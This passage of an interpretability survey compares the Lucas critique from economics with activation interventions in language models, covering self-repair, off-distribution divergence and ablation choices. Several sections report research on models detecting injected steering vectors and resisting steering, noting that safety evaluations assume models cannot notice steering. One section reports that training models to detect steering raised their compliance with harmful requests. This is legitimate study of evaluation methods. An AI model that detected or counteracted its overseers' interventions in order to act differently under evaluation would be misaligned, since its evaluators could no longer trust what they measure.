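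The last two cases show that a high η* is a warning, not proof, that the forecast will fail. If the alternative regime is short-lived or similar to the current one, people's beliefs change less or have less effect. A low η* doesn't guarantee that the forecast will hold either, because Leeper and Zha assume that people start with a firm belief in the current regime. They acknowledge that otherwise an intervention that looks modest can still have a large effect through beliefs.

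They then applied the statistic to decisions the Federal Reserve faced in the 1990s, using a model fitted to US data from 1959 to 1998. In September 1990 the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main short-term interest rate, was 8.20%. Holding it there for four years would have been far from modest, with the statistic at −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment. The Federal Reserve normally responds to the economy, so keeping the rate fixed would have required larger and larger departures from its usual behaviour, even though an unchanged rate may sound cautious.

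By contrast, raising the rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the next three months would have been modest, with −1.49 the largest of the three values. This intervention would still have had important consequences. Compared with the Federal Reserve's actual path, it raised the forecast probability of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the probability of low inflation in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. The rate increases of 1994 were also modest, with no value beyond 0.54 in either direction. Leeper and Zha concluded that many routine Federal Reserve decisions are modest and that a model like theirs can reliably forecast their effects.

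This conclusion relies partly on the theory, because the statistical model cannot represent a change in beliefs. A low η* shows only that the predicted effects would be ordinary. Leeper and Zha also had some evidence from the estimated effects of policy surprises, which were similar in several parts of the period.

*Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models* (Harrison, 2014) uses the same check to identify suspicious forecasts of the effects of forward guidance, a central bank's announcement about its future interest rates. In a standard model, a promise to keep rates four percentage points lower for two years could immediately raise annual inflation by about 50 points, which most economists find implausible. Harrison found that many experiments with such extreme results were not modest. When he restricted the announcements to modest ones, the effects became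 much smaller, and in many cases the path of interest rates hardly had to change. However, he judged the smaller effects by their plausibility and did not compare them with the results of real announcements.

### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

The modesty statistic helps an adviser judge a temporary departure from the usual rule. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proved that data from one rule can also predict what would happen under a different rule, given two main assumptions. The economy must respond linearly, so that doubling a shock doubles its effects. The policy rule must also affect people's behaviour only through the path of policy they expect, such as the interest rate now and in each future quarter.

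If both assumptions hold, people respond to an expected path of interest rates the same way whether it comes from a new rule or from a surprise under the old one. An economist can therefore combine the effects of past surprises to reproduce the path the new rule would have created. This requires evidence on surprises about future rates as well as the current one.

For example, suppose an oil shock leads the central bank to raise the interest rate by 1 point this quarter and 0 next quarter, and output falls by 2%. The economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had kept the rate unchanged. Past data give the effects of two kinds of surprise:

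| Surprise | Rate this quarter | Rate next quarter | Output this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise | +1 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Announcement of a later rise | 0 | +1 | −0.2 |

Subtracting one immediate rise and adding half of one announcement changes the rate by −1 this quarter and 0 next quarter, which cancels the bank's response. It also raises output by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so output would have fallen by 1.5% under the alternative rule. Both surprises arrive at the start, so people expect the whole path from then on, but in Leeper and Zha's experiments the central bank surprises people again every month.

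The second assumption rules out some of the cases that worried Lucas. In his model of inflation, for example, a rule that made inflation more erratic would change sellers' behaviour even if the expected path of policy stayed the same. The linearity assumption excludes Leeper and Zha's model, in which people's beliefs about the regime can shift sharply after a series of surprises.

A complete answer also requires a separate estimated surprise for every future period, but economists usually have only a few. McKay and Wolf proposed combining these to come as close as possible to the new rule. How well this works depends on how closely past surprises resemble the path the rule requires.

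### How far invariance extends

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from people's preferences and the available technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. But Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some forward-looking models were less stable than the backward-looking ones they were meant to replace. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, found that most parameters drifted in a model where they should in principle have been invariant. Deriving an equation from theory is therefore not enough to show that it will still hold when policy changes.

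Haavelmo had said that a relationship may survive some changes and not others. Leeper and Zha drew on a related point from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote in 1962 that a model is structural for a smaller class of changes when it assumes less about how the economy works. Their model describes only money demand and monetary policy in structural terms, so they expected its predictions to be reliable for a limited range of interventions. Rudebusch warned that equations that had survived past policy shifts might be unsuitable for analysing shifts outside historical experience.

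On this view, an economist should state the range of changes over which an equation is supposed to be invariant, then test whether it is. A superexogeneity test with enough power can do this for changes that have already happened. For a proposed change, the modesty statistic signals when the effects would fall outside the range the data cover.

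## Which parts of the economic argument apply to a neural network

The comparison between economic policy and activation interventions has no obvious published source, so each part needs checking. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using causal inference to work out which claims an interpretability experiment supports. Suppose changing an activation makes a model refuse a request. They accept that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is therefore the model's refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

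### Known equations and short summaries

A trained network's weights do not change while it runs, so each layer computes the same function whether its input came from a prompt or was set by a researcher. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) formally describes an intervention as replacing the equation for one activation with a constant while every other equation stays the same. Frisch called a system of equations autonomous if it allows this. A network's equations are autonomous by construction, which economists hope is also true of their structural equations.

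Researchers also know these equations. McGrath and colleagues point out that they can read every parameter and activation, and can run as many interventions as they like. Frisch's problem, that infinitely many equations fit the same data, therefore doesn't arise for the network as a whole. But the model in their study had 7 billion parameters with no obvious meaning. Nobody can reason with equations that long, so researchers look for a short summary, such as "this direction carries the sentiment of the sentence". Such a summary can be wrong in cases where the full equations still hold.

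A network also satisfies one condition that economists can only assume. McKay and Wolf assumed that a policy rule affects people only through the path of policy they expect. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) treats this assumption as a limit on where their method works. In a network, later layers respond only to the activations that reach them, however those were produced. If an intervention reproduced all of a natural run's activations at one layer, the output would be the same as in that run. Problems arise when the intervention creates a combination of activations that no natural run contains.

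### A summary that fits all the natural data

For example, suppose a network takes a number x, computes h₁ = x and h₂ = 2x, and then outputs:

y = h₁ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

ReLU, a common building block, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If natural inputs are never negative, then h₁ − h₂ is never positive, so the ReLU always returns 0 and the summary "y = h₁" fits every natural run perfectly. The table starts from the run with x = 1 and compares the summary with the actual output.

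| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Summary's prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural run, x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Set h₁ to 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Set h₁ to 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Set h₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy both from the run with x = 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| New kind of input, x = −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

No input produces the pair (1.5, 2), but the summary still gives the right answer. An intervention can therefore leave the natural distribution without making the experiment misleading, and Grant and colleagues also distinguish harmless from harmful divergence. The summary fails once h₁ exceeds h₂, because the ReLU then becomes active. The ReLU is a hidden pathway whose weights are the same in every row of the table.

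Raising h₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output by 3, so the effect claim is correct. But concluding that the network normally adds 1.5 to the output for each unit of h₁ would be a false natural-mechanism claim. A transfer claim can fail too, because an unusual input can activate the ReLU without any intervention, as the last row shows.

Natural data also fit the summary "y = h₂/2". Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence can't separate. An intervention can separate these two explanations. Setting h₂ to 4 while keeping h₁ at 1 leaves the output at 1, but "y = h₂/2" predicts 2. Even interventions that create unnatural activations therefore provide information that natural runs don't.

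The failure at h₁ = 3 closely matches Haavelmo's example of the banks. His equation held only while the banks kept to their old habit. Similarly, "y = h₁" holds as long as h₂ moves with h₁, but the intervention changes h₁ while keeping h₂ fixed.

A modest intervention is one too small to change people's beliefs about the policy regime. The nearest equivalent in the network is a change too small to activate the ReLU. The size of that change depends on the other activation. Starting from x = 1, a researcher can raise h₁ as far as 2, while starting from x = 10 the limit is 20. A value of 3 is ordinary for h₁ alone, so comparing it with past values of h₁ would not show that it exceeds the limit for x = 1.

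Patching one activation at a time can also give the wrong total. If the researcher copies activations from the run with x = 3 into the run with x = 1, copying h₁ alone raises the output by 3, copying h₂ alone changes nothing, and copying both raises it by only 2. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves, for idealised network connections, that patching single sites can miss such interactions. In 171 of the paper's 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both sites together.

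### Self-repair after an ablation

In Lucas's version of the argument, people also respond to the policy. Language models show something that looks similar, which researchers call self-repair. When a researcher ablates one component, later components often change their output in a way that partly makes up for the loss.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because replacing a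 layer's output also deprives later layers of information.

In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after attention layer 18 was ablated. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

A small equation from the same paper shows how fixed weights can produce this behaviour. Let y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The function f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. If u is 5 and a researcher sets x to 0, f becomes 5 and the output stays at 5. The rule for f is the same before and after the intervention.

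An economist could reply that people may also have fixed preferences and a fixed way of updating their beliefs, so only their decision rules change. This makes the two cases more alike. The remaining difference is memory. In Leeper and Zha's model, a long series of small surprises convinces people that the regime has changed. A network starts every separate run with the same weights and no record of earlier runs, so repeating an ablation doesn't change its effect.

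Self-repair also doesn't require a network to have adapted to missing parts. One suspected cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but the model that McGrath and colleagues studied had trained without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that some of the effect comes from simple rescaling. Before a model computes its final scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size. Removing an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm scales up everything that remains:

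change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Here S′ is the factor after the ablation. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the ablation removes that contribution and S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. The rescaling adds 0.30 to the original score, and removing the head's contribution, which is also rescaled, subtracts 0.51.

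This rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect when averaged across many layers, although Rushing and Nanda consider the figure only a rough guide. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model. They now warn that many cases may be side effects of taking the model off-distribution, and recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most. Self-repair also varied greatly between prompts and was sometimes larger than the direct effect that was lost.

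Another cause is that some components normally cancel part of what earlier ones add. If an early head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the score falls by only 0.3. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cancellation in ordinary runs of five of seven model families. On average, each layer's contribution pointed slightly against the previous layer's, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 on a scale from −1 (opposite direction) to 1 (same direction). The pattern developed only later in training, without any interventions.

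Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer opposed one layer's contribution more strongly when they increased it, and often partly replaced it when they removed it. The opposition began to weaken once the contribution was more than twice its natural size. They suggest this may be why effective steering sometimes needs up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. If they are right, steering often works only at strengths where the network's ordinary correction has started to weaken, so the strength needed is weak evidence of how strongly the feature acts in natural runs.

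Self-repair therefore makes ablation results harder to interpret even though the equations stay fixed. Mueller describes the general problem. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, ablating them one at a time changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. So a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

### Whether models detect injected activations

A language model might also detect an intervention. Rivera and Africa (2025) point out in *Steering Awareness* that safety evaluations often use steering on the assumption that the model can't detect it. If it can, its behaviour might partly be a response to noticing the steering.

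In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. The injection was ordinary steering with a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the word had appeared in its answer and then correctly named the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

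A model may appear to detect an injected vector because the vector makes it more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. However, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained the apparent detection in its own yes-or-no test. Whether this shift occurs may depend on the model and the question, so a detection rate means little without controls.

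In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the steering vector before asking the model whether it detected an injection. The model could therefore detect one only from stored activations for the earlier text, which was the same in every trial. When the model was asked without further explanation, an injection barely changed the probability of a yes. That probability rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

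*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces Gemma3-27B's detection of injected vectors to features that respond to the vectors and suppress other features that promote the answer "no". Removing the model's refusal direction made detection much more common. The base model output "yes" about equally often with and without an injection.

| Model and condition | Says yes with injection | Says yes without injection |
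|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma3-27B, base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B, chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, chat model without refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The Qwen figures are average probabilities of a yes, while the Gemma figures are shares of responses that reported an injection.

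Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that such results may show only that models can detect something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any intervention on its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises related findings that models are much better at detecting a change than at identifying what changed.

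Part of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, counts anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is not a direct translation of it into an answer. Whether anomaly detection counts matters less for interpreting a steering experiment, because a general response to unusual activations could affect the output either way, and the researcher could mistake this for an effect of the concept.

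There is still little evidence that this happens in ordinary experiments. Most of these models detected few injections unless the prompt or a change to the model encouraged detection. Lindsey also warns that injection puts models in an unnatural setting, so it is unclear how the results apply to more natural conditions.

### Whether models resist steering

A model could detect an injected vector without counteracting it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested for resistance by asking models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifted off the subject, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and there were no restarts in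 7,892 unsteered responses.

Most of these restarts don't require the model to detect the steering, because the off-topic text is enough to trigger them. When McKenzie and colleagues gave that text to the same model without steering it, the model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matched steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, but only about half of the steered ones did, so continued steering made a correction less likely to succeed.

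It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering still active, continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

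A network with fixed weights has no memory of earlier runs, but it does process the text it has already written, and that text can change the effect of the same steering vector. This is the nearest equivalent of changing expectations in the economic argument. A researcher who measures only the next token will miss this change, just as a forecast based on the first months of a new policy misses the effects of what people learn later.

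### Retraining as a change of regime

Retraining changes the weights, and so changes the equations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives an example from OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After training on example answers, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one.

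Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering. In Qwen 2.5 32B, detection of concepts absent from the training data rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false alarms. The training also made the models easier to steer towards wrong answers to factual questions. The success rate of this steering rose from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen, and it rose in the other four models tested. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering.

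In Gemma 2 9B, Rivera and Africa fitted a linear equation that predicted how an injected vector would change as it passed through the later layers. An equation of this form worked about equally well before and after retraining, with cosine similarities of 0.79 and 0.83 between predicted and actual changes. But the change predicted by the old model's equation did not trigger detection in the retrained model, which is the problem Lucas described.

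The retrained models had also adapted to a particular kind of intervention. Gemma detected most vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training, but few others. This resembles people learning a policy rule from experience, except that the training algorithm made the adjustment. Researchers therefore need to retest earlier results after retraining, especially if the training included the intervention they plan to use.

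### Economic terms and their network equivalents

| Economic term | Nearest equivalent in a network | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structural equations | The function that each layer computes | Researchers know a network's equations exactly, while economists have to estimate theirs |
| Reduced-form equation | A short summary, such as "y = h₁" | The match is close, but researchers can check the summary against the full network |
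| Policy change | An activation intervention | The intervention changes values in one run and leaves the weights alone |
| People changing their decision rules | Self-repair | The response follows a fixed rule and does not depend on earlier runs |
| Expectations about policy | Signs of the intervention in later activations or generated text | Detection is unreliable, and the model keeps no memory between separate runs |
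| Modest intervention | A change too small to activate a hidden pathway | The safe size depends on other activations, and beliefs play no part |
| Change of regime | Retraining | A training algorithm changes the weights, and it can change any part of the network, including parts that economists would treat as fixed preferences |

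## Proofs and measurements of how far interventions leave the natural distribution

In the network y = h₁ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂), setting h₁ to 1.5 caused no error but setting it to 3 did, although neither state was natural. How far an intervention moves the activations therefore matters, as well as whether they leave the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues treat whether divergence is harmful and how common it is as separate questions. For swaps between natural activations, geometry alone can partly explain how common divergence is.

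### Swapping coordinates

Suppose a network's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r. A researcher takes the first coordinate from a source at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and the second from a target at the top, (0, r). The result, (r, r), is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though both originals were natural.

That is the worst case. If the researcher picks both points uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9.5% of swaps produce a point outside it. But if the natural activations lie only on the disc's edge, nearly every swap produces a point off that edge.

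Grant and colleagues also prove a general version. Every swap stays within a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of its coordinate values. The proof builds each combination one swap at a time, so if every swap stays in the set, the combination must be in the set too. The four corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Among convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet it.

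The two-neuron "and" network shows why the choice of axes matters. Its four natural activations are the corners of a tilted square, so swapping a coordinate between two of them is guaranteed to give a corner only if the researcher first rotates the axes to align with the square's sides. DAS can avoid divergence by finding such a rotation when one exists, but if the natural activations fill a disc, swaps can land outside it under any rotation.

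Even when the possible activations form a box, swaps can produce unusual ones, because the theorem concerns which activations are possible, not how probable they are. If two coordinates are strongly correlated, for example, a swap can combine values that rarely occur together in natural runs. Swaps between random pairs of runs reproduce the natural distribution only if the swapped coordinates are statistically independent of the others.

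### Why steered activations match no prompt

The theorem by Mishra and colleagues that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt applies to a very different intervention, and its proof doesn't depend on the shape of the natural activations. For any two prompts, define the squared distance between the natural activation on one and the steered activation on the other:

D = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

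Here r′ is the natural activation, v is the steering vector, and r is the activation on the second prompt just before the researcher adds v. r′ and r + v match only if D is zero. If the MLPs use a smooth function such as tanh or GELU, D is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, sin x is zero only at isolated points. ReLU is not real-analytic, and it is zero for all negative inputs but not everywhere.

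The proof therefore needs only one choice of weights and steering vector for which D is not zero. For random steering vectors, Mishra and colleagues set v to zero and use the earlier theorem that different prompts almost surely give different activations. Each pair of prompts then matches with probability zero, and because there are only countably many pairs, the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero.

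A difference-of-means vector is harder to handle because it depends on the same weights as the activations. Mishra and colleagues construct suitable weights by hand, setting most to zero so that an activation encodes little more than a token or its position. In that network, adding the steering vector to one prompt's activation can produce the other prompt's activation only if the example prompts follow a very unusual pattern.

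The theorem has several assumptions:

- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps. "Almost surely" refers to this random draw, so the theorem doesn't certify any particular model, but an exception would need extraordinarily special weights.
- Each of the two sets of example prompts contains at least two prompts. The sets include prompts of different lengths, and there is no position at which all the prompts in a set have the same token.
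- Activations are real numbers with unlimited precision.

Chat prompts don't strictly meet the second assumption, because a chat template starts every prompt with the same tokens. This probably doesn't threaten the result. The proof uses the assumption to rule out coincidences, such as all the prompts in one set ending with one token and all the prompts in the other set ending with a different token. A chat template gives the prompts in both sets the same ending.

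The third assumption is false for every real model. An activation with 2,048 coordinates stored as 16-bit numbers has fewer than 10⁹⁸⁶⁵ possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must produce the same activation at the last position. An argument about zero volume can't rule out that a prompt also produces a given steered activation, though this count doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover rounded activations.

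Their experiments used the one-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and the half-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen 2.5. They steered each model with a refusal vector on ten harmful prompts, and towards an "evil" persona on ten prompts about personal and social questions. They then searched for matching prompts with SipIt, an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model. It also found no match in a version of Llama compressed to 4-bit precision.

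SipIt's failure at the first token is limited evidence that no prompt can reproduce a steered activation. The activation there depends on a single token, so SipIt has only as many candidates as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A longer prompt could produce a closer activation at a later position. Mishra and colleagues tried adding examples of compliance to the prompt and using an automatic prompt optimiser, but neither reproduced the steered activations. When they told the Llama model to copy out a steered response, it did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match those of the steered run.

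The larger limitation is that the theorem applies equally to a negligible amount of steering, because its countability argument doesn't account for distance. Some prompt might still produce a nearby activation with the same effect. To find out, researchers have to measure how far steered activations are from natural ones and compare that with the ordinary distances between natural activations.

### Measured divergence

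Grant and colleagues made this comparison with the earth mover's distance (EMD). If we treat two sets of activations as piles of earth, the EMD is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other.

For example, suppose a network's natural activations are single numbers, half of them 0 and half 10. An intervention that changes every 0 to 10 and every 10 to 0 moves each activation by 10, but the EMD is 0 because the distribution of values is unchanged. An intervention that changes only the 0s to 10 gives an EMD of 5, even though every activation is now 10, which is a natural value.

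A raw EMD can therefore be large even when an intervention only changes the mix of natural activations. It is also rarely zero for two finite samples from the same distribution. Grant and colleagues address both problems by calculating a baseline. They match each intervened activation with a natural one that has the properties the intervention was meant to produce, then measure the EMD between the matched activations and the original natural ones. In the second example, the matched activations would all be 10, so the baseline would equal the raw EMD of 5 and there would be no excess divergence.

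They applied this to three methods:

| Method | Model | Sample | Natural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference of means | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over all layers | 100 contexts at 4 token positions | Prompts in which the swapped information occurs naturally |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations | The activations that the autoencoder received |
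| Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace | A 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model | 1,000 activations | Activations with the values the swap should produce |

For all three methods, the earth mover's distance between natural and intervened activations was above the baseline. The two sets also differed visibly when plotted along the two directions in which the activations varied most.

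Activations can diverge from the natural distribution for different reasons, depending on the method. Adding a difference of means gives the activations the target group's average but leaves the shape of their distribution unchanged, so they can match the target group only if both groups have the same shape. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error causes divergence even when the researcher isn't trying to change any behaviour. DAS combines parts of two natural activations, which causes the divergence in the disc example.

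The distances are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because EMD is in the same units as the activations, whose typical size varies between layers. Each result is meaningful only when compared with its own baseline. The samples also cover only three experiments, although all three are standard.

High behavioural accuracy does not guarantee low divergence. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to sort artificial activations into ten classes using two features and 16 coordinates of noise, then ran two versions of DAS on it. The usual version, which rewards swaps for producing the predicted output, had an IIA of 99.7% and an EMD of 0.032 along the two features. The other version, which rewards swaps for staying close to natural activations with the intended values, had an IIA of 99.9% and an EMD of 0.007. The usual version diverged more than four times as much, although its IIA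 was only 0.2 percentage points lower.

Some published experiments go much further than these. Grant and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lindsey and others that multiplied feature values by up to 15. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* reports that even mild extrapolation can distort a comparison between methods. The study compared patching one site with patching two. At first, the single patches extended beyond both runs' values by up to half the distance between them, while the joint patches stopped at the other run's value. With these ranges, joint patching appeared worse than single patching at testing at least one possible interaction in 105 of 185 runs. When the joint patches covered the same range as the single patches, this happened in only 9.

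None of these measurements shows that an explanation is wrong. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless or pernicious depending on its effect and on the claim being made, and it may not be possible to tell from distance alone which part of the network produced an output.

### How the replacement value changes a finding

Researchers can partly control divergence by choosing what to insert, but no choice is automatically natural. For example, if a component outputs only −1 and 1, equally often, zero ablation and mean ablation both insert 0, which it never outputs. Resample ablation inserts a value the component produced on another input, so the value may conflict with the other activations in the current run.

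Many comparisons use the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition heads use this information to turn the Name Mover heads' attention away from "John", and the Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

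*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring some activations from the original run. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The other replaces the key tokens with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary one.

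Noise and token replacement led to different conclusions about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16, as earlier work had found, but the peak was much less noticeable with token replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, depending on how many layers were restored at a time.

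They also found signs that noise had disrupted the circuit in GPT-2 small:

| Measurement | Ordinary prompts | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers' attention | 0.58 on the right name | Same pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged | 0.26 on the right name, 0.21 on the other |
| Share of the lost preference for the right name that returns after restoring the S-Inhibition heads | – | 1.04 | 0.49 |

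Restoring the S-Inhibition heads fully repaired the output under token replacement but only half repaired it under noise, apparently because other damaged information still reached the Name Movers. Noise also made one head that detects repeated names look harmful to the task, although earlier evidence suggested it helps.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and some of the differences may have another cause. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum supplies a competing answer, whereas noise mainly removes information. The two experiments would therefore test slightly different things even if both kept the network on distribution. Also, on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise did.

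Li and Janson looked for the least disruptive constant instead. On the same task in GPT-2 small, they compared each replacement with a matched-prompt ablation, which inserts the component's value from the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context intact, so they considered it the best of the earlier methods. The table includes the ratios that they used to estimate spoofing:

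| Replacement | Damage from the best constant as a share of damage from this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with different names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

The rank correlations show that zero ablation changes how the components rank in importance as well as the size of their effects, so a researcher who used it to select the most important components would pick a noticeably different set.

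The choice of replacement also affected whether Wang and colleagues' manual circuit looked like a good explanation. Researchers evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much the output changes. With mean, resample or matched-prompt ablation, Li and Janson's search found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less error than the manual one. With the best constants as replacements, it found a circuit of the same size with only 29% less error, so the manual circuit looked much closer to the best available.

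They found a similar effect when they located factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They removed the subject of a sentence, restored attention layers at the last token, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. When they removed the subject with noise, the most effective group of five layers recovered 20.2%. When they replaced it with an optimised constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise but only 1.7% with the constant, so the noise measurements may have overstated how much these layers contribute.

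A sharper result isn't necessarily more accurate. Noise gave the sharper peak in Zhang and Nanda's test of MLP layers but the less sharp one here, and neither experiment had a known right answer. The best constant is chosen to preserve the output, whether or not the network ever produces that value. It reduces the damage from conflicting information but doesn't ensure that the resulting activations are natural.

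### Interactions that grow with patching distance

Even when an intervention uses a value from a real prompt, the result can depend heavily on which prompt the value came from. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain why with four runs in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Suppose a component outputs m, the rest of the network contributes b, and the final output is m × b. On the original prompt, m is 3 and b is 2, and on the other prompt, both are 1.

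| Run | m | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Original prompt with m from the other prompt | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Other prompt with m from the original prompt | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Other prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting m in the original run lowers the output by 4, while restoring it in the other run raises the output by only 2. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2

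If the other prompt had given m a value of 2, halfway to the original, the two effects would have been 2 and 1 and the interaction only 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general limit for smooth networks:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature)

The curvature describes how nonlinear the later layers are over the range between the four runs. If they are exactly linear there, the interaction is zero at any distance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads in GPT-2 small from their original values to those of another prompt, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

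They then ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small twice, once by corrupting each head and once by restoring it. The more the two prompts differed, the less the rankings agreed:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
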